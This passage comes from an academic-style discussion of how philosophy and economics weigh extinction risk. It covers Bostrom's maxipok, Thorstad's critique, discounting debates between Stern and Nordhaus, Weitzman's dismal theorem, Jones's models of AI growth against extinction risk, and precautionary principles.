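The difference matters for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator on Long Island. Some people feared that it could produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it and destroy the Earth as we know it. The Crimson's writer expressed Posner's estimate as 600 expected deaths over a decade, which implies a chance of about one in ten million. That risk costs $60 million if extinction costs $600 trillion, but $4.2 billion if each of the 600 deaths costs $7 million.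 The second figure is more than twice the $2 billion that Congress was paying for the machine.

Harvard physicists told the newspaper that Posner's risk estimate was wrong. One of them, Gary Feldman, said that risk-benefit analysis is useful "only if the risk is non-zero". Hans Bethe had given Horace Dudley a similar answer about the atmosphere, and both answers are open to the same doubt about whether the calculation is right. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh accepted that uncertain probabilities make expected value harder to apply to extinction. But he thought that without cost-benefit analysis, governments would have no disciplined way to take account of so large a loss.

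### Parfit, Bostrom and the size of the future

Posner's figures give little or no weight to people who aren't yet alive. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought those people mattered most. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater.

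He must have been counting more than the dead. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. The second war would prevent all human history in that time.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives of normal length. If people settled other star systems and ran minds on computers, he estimated at least 10⁵². Even with the smaller number, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives.

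These sums rest on moral assumptions, which Bostrom states openly, that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. The axioms don't imply any of these assumptions. Economists who discount later welfare reject the assumption about timing, and many philosophers reject the one about people who don't yet exist.

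Bostrom concluded that people who want to do good impartially should "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule *maxipok*. He derived it from expected value and described it as at best a rule of thumb, so it is not a lexical priority, though it looks like one.

### Where expected value still permits the gamble

Suppose the future has value *V*, and a technology adds a benefit *b* if it doesn't cause extinction. Someone maximising expected value develops it when

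*p* < *b* / (*V* + *b*).

With *V* at 100 and *b* at 10, the formula gives 1/11. The table applies it to Bostrom's estimates, counting each life as one unit.

| What the technology would do | Highest acceptable *p* with 10¹⁶ future lives | Highest acceptable *p* with 10⁵² future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Save a million lives | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10⁴⁶ |
| Save a billion lives | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10⁴³ |
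| Make the whole future 10% better | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Make the whole future ten times as good | 90% | 90% |

The lexical duty forbids the technology in every row if *p* is above zero. Expected-value reasoning is almost as strict when the benefit happens only once. Even a cure that saved a billion people would not justify a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. But when the benefit lasts as long as humanity does, it grows in proportion to what is at stake, so the size of the future does not affect the decision. A 10% improvement to every later century would justify a 5% risk of extinction, whether we expect ten more centuries or ten million.

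In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives on an unspoiled Earth. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving this up for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. Yet the gamble has the higher expected value if the better future is more than a thousand times as good.

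One way to avoid this is to say that value has an upper limit, so that no future could be a thousand times better than that one. But then the importance of helping someone today would depend on how much good already exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd. The case also raises the problem of fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else.

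### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we should expect so much future. Many of the people most worried about extinction think the danger is high, and Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions estimates of one in six and nearly one in five for this century. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that such pessimism makes reducing the risk less valuable.

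A simple model shows why. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that every century humanity survives has the same value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of future centuries:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, that is 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is 999.

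Suppose someone removes this century's risk but leaves the later risks as they were. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, and after that can expect another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. The gain is one century, whatever the value of *r*. Halving this century's risk adds half a century.

This is far less than Bostrom's calculation suggests. His smaller estimate implies a billion lives a century for ten million centuries. If the risk is 20% in every century, then reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 50 lives, not 100 million. Bostrom's figure assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will last the full billion years. Thorstad similarly argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing risk well below the leading estimates.

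Thorstad's argument also makes expected-value reasoning much less like Jonas's prohibition. If humanity can expect only four more centuries of a billion lives each, a technology that saves a million people is worth an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 4,000, compared with the limit of 1 in 10 billion in the table. Jonas's position doesn't change, because he never based it on how long humanity would last.

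### Replies to Thorstad

The main reply is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Removing this century's risk then raises the expected number of centuries from 800 to 1,000. Bostrom gives reasons to expect such a fall: no single disaster could destroy settlements on many planets, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a more advanced civilisation would be better at anticipating threats.

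Thorstad agrees that this is the best way to defend the astronomical value of reducing risk, but on his blog, Reflective Altruism, he argues that the hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that its defenders haven't offered enough evidence to change that. His scepticism is reasonable, since the technologies that might make humanity safer don't exist yet and could bring dangers of their own. But even if the hypothesis is unlikely, it can greatly increase the expected value of reducing risk. In the example, someone who gives it a 10% chance and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk per century should value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries rather than one.

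*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a related point about conflicting estimates of a constant risk. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5% a century. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this was at least ten times too high. If both estimates seem equally credible, then for someone deciding whether to prevent a particular danger, such as an asteroid, they are together equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.8% a century. This is lower than their midpoint of about 5% because humanity lasts much longer if Ng is right, so most of the expected future lies in that case.

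This helps less than it seems to. Preventing a one-in-a-million danger is worth more if the other risks are low, because there is more future to save. But if the risk stays constant from century to century, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value, whichever estimate is right. Bostrom's defenders can get close to his numbers only if the risk falls or later centuries become more valuable.

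### Is any surviving future good enough?

MacAskill and Assadi criticise maxipok for a different reason. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill had already argued that improving the futures in which humanity survives is a separate task from preventing extinction. He and Assadi now argue that focusing only on survival may make the future worse.

They imagine a 1% chance that terrorists will use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the free future is worth 100, keeping separate governments has an expected value of 99, and the world government has a value of 95. The world government is still the right choice under maxipok, and also under the lexical duty, at least if that duty protects only humanity's existence.

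Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or almost worthless, since only the choice between survival and catastrophe would then matter much. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy* and consider several defences of it. One defence is that any civilisation that survives will eventually discover what is good and pursue it. They reply that a permanent dictator might discover what is good and not care. Another is that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest, so any other future is worth almost nothing by comparison. But different groups could divide the resources and put only some to the best use, which would produce a future of intermediate value.

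They also reject the idea that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. They think institutions or values are at least as likely to become fixed this century as humanity is to go extinct, for instance because advanced AI systems enforce a constitution indefinitely.

On an online forum, one reader of a summary of the paper *Against Maxipok* objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, as Bostrom had said, so a few cases where it goes wrong don't refute it. Its critics would have to offer another rule that works better in practice. The same reader suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most permanent mistakes would cost humanity more than 90% of what it could have achieved and would therefore already count as existential catastrophes. Another reader pointed out that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree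 on which values to make permanent.

These are good defences of maxipok as practical advice, but accepting them means accepting that it isn't a basic principle. The world-government example still shows that reducing the risk of extinction can require too great a sacrifice. A reader of Forethought's edition of *Against Maxipok* raised the more practical difficulty that people often don't know what would reduce the risk. Some think that slowing AI development would make humanity safer, while others think that careful developers need to stay ahead of reckless ones.

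### If only existing people count

Bostrom's large numbers don't count if we owe nothing to people who might never exist. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive and deprives them of the rest of their lives. Parfit's second war, which kills everyone, is then only about 1% worse than his first, which kills 99% of people.

The price of extinction is still high. At $7 million a life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is worth $56 billion. But expected-value reasoning no longer comes close to ruling out the gamble, which looks more like risky surgery. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and a technology would give each of them ten more if it didn't kill them. If every year of life counts equally, the technology is worth developing at any risk of extinction below 20%. If it would give them 400 more years, the limit rises to about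 91%.

Someone who counts only existing people may still care about what happens after they die. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought of humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, and the lives of people's children and grandchildren. Extinction would end that project, so people now engaged in it have a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on adding up future lives. They would demand a larger benefit before risking extinction than a calculation based only on their own remaining years would suggest. How much larger depends on how much the project matters to them.

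## Discounting: how economics values a distant catastrophe

Bostrom counted a life a million years from now as much as a life today, but economists who advise governments usually discount later costs and benefits. To prevent a billion dollars of damage in 200 years, a government that discounts at 0.1% a year should be willing to spend up to about $819 million today. At 5%, it should spend no more than about $45,000.

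Whether the same arithmetic applies to human extinction depends on why economists discount. They have two different reasons, and the usual formula combines them. The formula goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save.

### The Ramsey rule

Extra money does less for the rich than for the poor. Economists express this with a number η (eta). If someone consumes an amount *c*, one more unit adds *c*^(−η) to their welfare. When η is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gains half as much welfare from an extra dollar, and when η is 2, a quarter as much.

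Suppose people consume *c* today and their consumption grows at a yearly rate *g*, so that in *t* years they consume *c* × e^(*gt*). One more unit adds *c*^(−η) to welfare today and *c*^(−η) × e^(−η*gt*) in year *t*. Pure time preference, at a rate δ (delta), multiplies the later figure by e^(−δ*t*). Dividing the later value by the present one gives the weight of a unit in year *t*:

e^(−(δ + η*g*)*t*).

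The discount rate is therefore

δ + η*g*.

The growth term η*g* discounts future dollars on the assumption that our descendants will be richer and so will get less from an extra dollar. Unlike pure time preference, it gives everyone's welfare equal weight. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about 55 times as rich in 200 years, and if η is 1, an extra dollar will then add about 1/55 as much to welfare as it does now.

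| Yearly discount rate | Weight of a loss in 200 years | Later losses equal to one today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 1.5% | 0.05 | 20 |
| 5% | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

The first two rates are values economists have proposed for pure time preference, so they apply to welfare itself. A rate of 5% usually includes the growth term and applies only to goods. Applying it to deaths would mean treating one death today as worse than 20,000 deaths in 2226.

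### Stern's 0.1%

The Stern Review used a pure time preference of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nicholas Stern, the British economist who led it, agreed with Ramsey that being born later is no reason to count for less. The only reason he accepted for a pure time preference above zero was that later people might never exist.

If humanity faces the same small risk of extinction δ every year, its chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−δ*t*), the same factor that pure time preference would produce. The weight of 0.82 in the table is then the chance that anybody will be alive in 200 years. Rendall doubts that any British government before the twentieth century would have put the risk close to the 10% a century that Stern's figure implies.

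Stern's δ is therefore a probability in an expected-value calculation, and he gives full weight to the welfare of anyone who does exist. But projects can also fail even if humanity survives. A sea wall is useless if everyone has moved inland. If the chance that nobody will benefit justifies a discount, the discount should include risks like this too, and it would then differ from project to project. It seems clearer to put such risks into the estimate of each project's benefits.

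### Nordhaus's case for market rates

William Nordhaus, an American economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, thought Stern's rate was far too low. In his own climate model at the time, he set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. With growth of 2%, that gives a discount rate of 5.5%, close to the return he observed on investments.

His main argument is that people could invest the money instead. A million dollars invested at 5% grows to about $22 billion in 200 years. If a government instead spends the million to prevent a billion dollars of damage 200 years from now, it leaves our descendants poorer than they could have been. A low discount rate can therefore harm the people it is supposed to help.

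Nordhaus also objected to economists imposing their own ethical views. Market rates show how people trade the present against the future, and he thought public policy should respect that. To show what Stern's choice implies, he imagined a flaw in the climate that would reduce world consumption by 0.1% from the year 2200 onwards, for ever. With Stern's values of δ and η, people today should give up 56% of a year's consumption to remove it, but raising δ to 1.5% while keeping η the same reduces that to about a third of 1%.

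The appeal to market behaviour is the weaker argument, because people who will live in 200 years can't take part in today's markets. The argument about alternative investments doesn't depend on anyone's ethical opinions, but it holds only if somebody makes the investment, leaves it alone for two centuries and passes it on. More importantly, after an extinction there would be nobody for the $22 billion to compensate, so this argument justifies market rates only for losses that money can compensate for.

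Others have defended pure time preference on ethical grounds. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) argue in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* that Stern ignored *agent-relative ethics*, which lets people care more about those close to them. They trace this view to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world. This view is a reasonable account of how much people must sacrifice to benefit strangers, but it gives less support to putting strangers in danger. For example, being allowed to spend more on their own children does not entitle parents to bury poison where other people's children will dig it up.

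### When the danger changes the discount rate

Both terms of the Ramsey rule cause problems in decisions about catastrophe. Stern's δ is based on a fixed risk of extinction, but policy might reduce that risk. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to survive another 1,000 years. A policy that permanently halved the risk would raise that to 2,000. An economist who kept δ at 0.1% would weight future years the same with and without the policy, and so would miss the entire benefit of the extra 1,000 years.

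The remedy is to model the risk of extinction separately from the discount rate and let that risk vary with what people do. The estimated value of reducing the risk isn't always large under this approach. Thorstad showed that removing the risk for this century alone adds only a century to humanity's expected future.

Discounting for growth assumes that future people will be richer, but a catastrophe could make them poorer. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, with η at 2 and δ at 0.1%, the discount rate would be minus 1.9%. A loss of $100 in a century would then count as about $670 today. Rendall argues that we may discount costs and benefits that would leave future people better off than we are, but should give at least full weight to those that would leave them worse off.

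So a high η favours the present generation if growth continues, because that generation is then the poorer one. But it favours protecting the future if there might be a collapse, because extra consumption would be worth most to people who had very little.

### The dismal theorem

Economists have long known that uncertainty about growth should lower the discount rate. If growth varies in a bell-shaped (normal) pattern with a known spread *s*, the formula becomes

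δ + η*g* − ½η²*s*².

With η at 2 and a spread of two percentage points a year, the new term subtracts only 0.08 of a percentage point. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked what happens if people have to estimate the spread from limited experience. His answer, which he called the *dismal theorem*, has four steps.

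1. **Estimating the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely.** Someone who has seen only ten observations can't rule out that the true spread is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with *fat tails*, in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. If the spread is known, a fall ten times as large as the spread has a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴. If ten observations are the only evidence, the probability is about 8 in 10 million.
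2. **Extra consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people become poorer.** When η is 2, a further unit is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth.
3. **The expected value of a future unit is infinite.** Still with η at 2, each further halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The sum over all possible outcomes is finite only if each further halving eventually becomes less than a quarter as likely as the one before. With a known spread, it does. With ten observations, the hundredth halving is about 90% as likely as the ninety-ninth, so the terms keep growing and the total has no limit.
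4. **A minimum level of consumption makes the total finite again, but the answer then depends on that minimum.** Weitzman assumed that people die if their consumption falls below some level, and he inferred that level from the amount a society would pay to avoid a small risk of its own destruction.

This last step brings back Posner's problem of putting a price on extinction. Weitzman expressed the price as a multiple of a year's consumption per person. With a multiple of 100, roughly the value of a statistical life, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. He thought the multiple for civilisation should be much higher, and with a multiple of 1,000 the minimum falls to about 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption is then worth up to a million times as much as it is today, instead of up to 10,000 times. In the worst outcomes, this hundredfold difference is larger than the sixteenfold difference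 between discounting at 0.1% and at 1.5% over 200 years. Weitzman concluded that the unknown price of catastrophe could matter more than the discount rate.

More evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it. For any particular price, enough observations will bring the calculation close to the right answer. But however many observations there are, a high enough price will make the extreme outcomes dominate again. These outcomes are hard to learn about because, as Weitzman observes, people rarely see such catastrophes.

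He illustrated the theorem with 22 studies of *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He thought that together they suggested a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then added the greenhouse gases that warming might release from soils and permafrost. This small feedback raises 10°C to about 22.6°C, because each addition to an already strong feedback has a larger effect than the last. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

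### Nordhaus and Millner on the theorem

Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only if the probability distribution has fat enough tails and people are so averse to risk that the value of extra consumption rises quickly enough as they approach ruin. He also doubted the climate example. By Rendall's account, Nordhaus thought a catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damages, and scientists and governments who stayed improbably complacent as the warnings accumulated. If people took the theorem at face value, he wrote, they would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over every conceivable disaster.

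Later research supports Nordhaus on the first point. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2°C and 5°C, which makes Weitzman's temperatures look too high. Weitzman's answer on complacency was that the climate responds so slowly that people might recognise the danger too late to avoid it. He also thought the damage from extreme warming would remain almost completely unknown, even if physics limited the temperature.

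Weitzman replied to Nordhaus within months, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to the particular model. Rendall's example of the homeowner with two advisers comes from that article. Its reasoning is much more modest than the theorem because it requires only a large possible loss, not an infinite one, which would raise the same difficulties as Pascal's wager.

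In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), the economist Antony Millner sorted the criticisms into three groups. One group said the theorem had no bearing on cost-benefit analysis, because it concerns the value of one *certain* extra unit of future consumption, and no climate policy can guarantee that unit to a ruined world. Another denied that the tails were fat. Millner agreed that these two criticisms were formally valid against Weitzman's original model, but thought that extending the model could overcome them.

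He found the third group more convincing. These critics questioned the assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be, the infinite result disappears, but somebody has to decide what the limit is. Millner showed that even if each individual's loss were limited, society might still treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad if it gave people more and more priority as their welfare neared its lower limit. He also pointed out that the usual welfare formulas work poorly for catastrophes that change the number of people. Extinction is the extreme case, since it leaves no poor survivors for whom an extra dollar could be worth a million times as much.

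### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysis usually evaluates one project at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can go badly wrong when a society faces several large dangers, such as nuclear terrorism, a deadly virus and climate change. Even if preventing each one alone is worth the cost, preventing all of them may not be.

In a simple version of their model, each catastrophe would destroy part of the world's consumption, and preventing it takes a fixed share of consumption for ever. The benefits of preventing different catastrophes add up, but the costs multiply, because each new payment comes from people whom earlier payments have made poorer. Suppose η is 2 and there are two such catastrophes. Preventing either one takes a third of consumption, and society would give up as much as 37.5% to prevent one alone. Preventing one therefore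 leaves people better off, but preventing both leaves them with four-ninths of their consumption and slightly worse off than if they had prevented neither.

The numbers are deliberately large, and the problem mostly disappears if prevention is cheap. Extinction risks also interact in the other direction, because removing one makes it more valuable to remove another. If two independent dangers each have a 20% chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving. Removing the first raises that by 16 percentage points, and removing the second adds 20 more. In both cases a government has to consider the dangers together. If it followed a separate rule to prevent each catastrophe at any price, it could easily have to spend more than the society has.

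### Jones on AI: growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies these ideas to artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper that a journal published in 2024. He asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% or 2% risk of killing everyone, and that society chooses how many years to use it. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption forever.

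The solution depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. At a risk of 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of 6, or 0.06 of a year's consumption, and the gain is 0.10, so it is worth continuing. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

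| Value of η | Years of AI use at 1% risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted | Years of AI use at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With η at 1, people should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1%, but none if it is 2%. Jones says he made up both figures for illustration, and experts' estimates easily cover that range, so a government can't use the table to decide what to do.

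The results for higher values of η are more robust. When η is above 1, the welfare that consumption can provide has an upper limit. On Jones's figures, with η at 2, present welfare is 6 and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so people should refuse a single gamble for infinite wealth if its chance of killing everyone is above one in seven. This is close to the threshold of one in eleven in the worked case because, in both cases, the best outcome is only modestly better than the present.

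Jones found one important exception. If AI also helped people live longer, much larger risks could be acceptable, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

The discount rate doesn't appear in the table because it cancels out. A survivor enjoys the higher consumption in every later year, and someone who dies loses every later year, so discounting reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion. Population cancels for the same reason. Arguments between Stern's followers and Nordhaus's therefore don't affect this choice.

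The risk a person should accept depends on their income. With η at 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone with half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only about 0.8%. There is no single risk that everyone would agree to take, yet everyone would have to bear whatever risk somebody chose, which is the problem of consent that troubled Jonas.

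In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP (national income) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

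The main version of the model has a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. This counts only people already alive. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, the best share rises to 29.5% of GDP.

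Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mainly when the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has good evidence on how much risk a given amount of safety spending would remove. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones doesn't claim to know the exact number. His more secure conclusion is that large-scale spending could be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about later generations.

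Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent them than governments do now. They also think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

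The discount rate matters little for dangers this close. Jones discounts by 1% a year, so a loss in ten years counts for about 90% of its full value. At 5%, it would still count for about 60%.

### What discounting does to Jonas's duty

Discounting seems to conflict most with Jonas's view when the catastrophe is far away. Suppose a company wants to bury a substance that will certainly kill everyone in 200 years, when eight billion people will be alive. At an annual discount rate of 0.1%, their deaths count as about 6.5 billion deaths today. At 1.5%, they count as about 400 million, and at 5%, about 360,000. A government that used the 5% rate would let humanity die out in 200 years rather than lose half a million people now.

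Hardly any economist would defend that last choice, and the Ramsey rule doesn't support it. The growth term exists because an extra dollar does less for richer people, but being rich doesn't make a person's death any less bad. Richer people will also pay more to stay alive. Pricing their lives correctly means using that higher valuation, which exactly cancels the discount when η and *g* are the only reasons for discounting. Let *u* be the welfare from a year of life in the future, *m* the welfare from one more dollar then, and *m*₀ the welfare from one more dollar now. The year of life is worth *u*/*m* future dollars, and each of those is worth *m*/*m*₀ dollars today. Multiplying the two gives *u*/*m*₀, which doesn't depend on *m*.

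Only pure time preference is left. If it stands for the chance that humanity will already have died out, as it does for Stern, it doesn't reduce anyone's claim to protection. If it is a real preference for earlier welfare, as a δ of 1.5% would be, it makes a later extinction count for less than an earlier one. Jonas would reject that, and his argument is stronger in this example, because the company acts today and isn't excused by the fact that the people it will kill have not been born yet.

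Even a real preference for earlier welfare does not change the assessment of many of the gambles that worried Jonas. A fire in the atmosphere would have killed everyone in 1945, so their deaths would not have been discounted. In the worked case, discounting reduces the value of all later years whether or not the society develops the technology, so the limit on *p* stays at 1/11.

Discounting therefore weakens a duty like Jonas's only if people treat the end of humanity as an ordinary loss of consumption, which richer descendants could bear more easily or a larger inheritance could compensate for. Jonas's more basic objection is that economists put a finite price on extinction at all, as both Stern and Nordhaus do. Someone could accept his prohibition and still discount roads and power stations at 5%, just as a government can refuse to consider slave labour without calculating what it would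 save. Other economists, including Graciela Chichilnisky, have instead tried to change how they add up costs and benefits over time. Her axioms prevent either the present or the far future from deciding every choice.

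## Precautionary principles limited to catastrophe

Many governments have adopted rules that are weaker than Jonas's prohibition but allow action before costs and benefits have been fully calculated. A *precautionary principle* holds that a serious possible harm can justify preventive action before anyone has proved the harm. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and provides that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

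This wording rules out little more than one excuse for doing nothing. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that people who take no precautions still comply with it, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. For example, a minister who refuses to restrict a pesticide because farmers need the income has not broken the rule. The word "cost-effective" leaves even more room for disagreement. It could mean the cheapest way to reach an agreed level of safety, or that the safety is worth what is given up for it, which is usually the point in dispute. In the worked case, both sides could quote Principle 15 at a *p* of 5%, because they disagree about whether avoiding that risk is worth giving up a 10% improvement.

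The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also covers a stronger version, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at the 1998 Wingspread conference. Under it, people *should* take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, and the activity's proponents carry the burden of proof. But even a small harm can trigger this version, and it doesn't specify which precautions to take.

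### Harm, evidence and response

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every precautionary principle has three parts: a harm, a standard of evidence and a response. One complete version is "If animal tests suggest that a chemical causes birth defects, the government must ban it until further tests show that it is safe." Changing any of the three parts produces a different principle, so people who all say they believe in precaution can disagree about almost every case.

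Precautionary principles limited to catastrophe set a high *harm threshold*, which separates catastrophic outcomes from all others. They might set it at the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, or at extinction, and leave lesser harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The standard of evidence is harder to set. Scientists usually take more care to avoid reporting a false connection than to avoid missing a real one. A regulator may have good reason to do the opposite, because a false alarm about a solvent costs money, while a missed danger may kill people. If the standard is very low, any frightening story will meet it, but Turner and Hartzell observe that a high standard makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

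Possible responses include giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and preparing to repair it afterwards. Repair is impossible after extinction, the most important case here, because nobody would be left to do it. Choosing among the other responses is hard when engineers don't understand how a disaster would happen, because they can't easily tell which safeguard would stop it.

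### Gardiner and Shue

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He took most of his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, maximin is reasonable when

- people cannot know the probabilities, or have only very unreliable estimates of them;
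- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have outcomes nobody could accept; and
- those outcomes are realistic.

The worked example meets every condition except the first, because everyone knows *p*. If nobody knew it, Gardiner's principle would favour the present course, which guarantees 100 and forgoes a possible gain of only 10. But the principle would no longer apply if the improved world were worth 1,000 and people cared a great deal about the difference. Jonas would still reject the gamble, whereas Gardiner's principle rules out gambling with humanity only when the possible gain is modest. The economist Jonathan Aldred removes this limit by reading the second condition to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh, which brings the principle much closer to a lexical duty.

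Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, argues that prompt action is a duty, whatever the exact probability of disaster, when three conditions hold. The possible losses must be massive. Their likelihood must pass a minimum, which it does if scientists understand the mechanism that would cause the losses and can see the conditions for it building up. And prevention must not cost too much. Shue stresses that an unknown probability is not necessarily small. He wants people to keep reducing the danger until further reductions become inordinately expensive or compelling evidence shows that the disaster was unlikely all along.

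Shue's second condition, the "anti-paranoia requirement", gives Jonas's phrase "well-grounded possibility" a clearer meaning. Greenhouse gases meet it because physicists have long understood how they trap heat and can measure them accumulating in the air. Shue's principle is also clearer than Jonas's about atmospheric ignition, since the 1946 calculations were the sort of contrary evidence that would let him stop worrying.

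Shue adds that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. His example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that it might break up, and research published in 2014 concluded that a collapse lasting two or three centuries had already become unstoppable. People who wait for a reliable probability before acting may therefore get it too late to prevent the disaster.

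This principle has two weaknesses. Shue concedes that he needs to say more about when a cost is inordinate, which is the main question when the danger is extinction. The requirement of a well-understood mechanism also excludes new and poorly understood dangers, which may be no less deadly. Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, deal with cases in which regulators can say only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between 0 and 1. They think regulators should prevent the harm if it would be worse than losing the benefit needlessly. Extinction is worse than losing almost any benefit, so their rule would forbid almost any technology whose risk of causing extinction was this uncertain. How much the rule forbids therefore depends on how easily a danger qualifies as completely uncertain.

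### Steel and Sunstein

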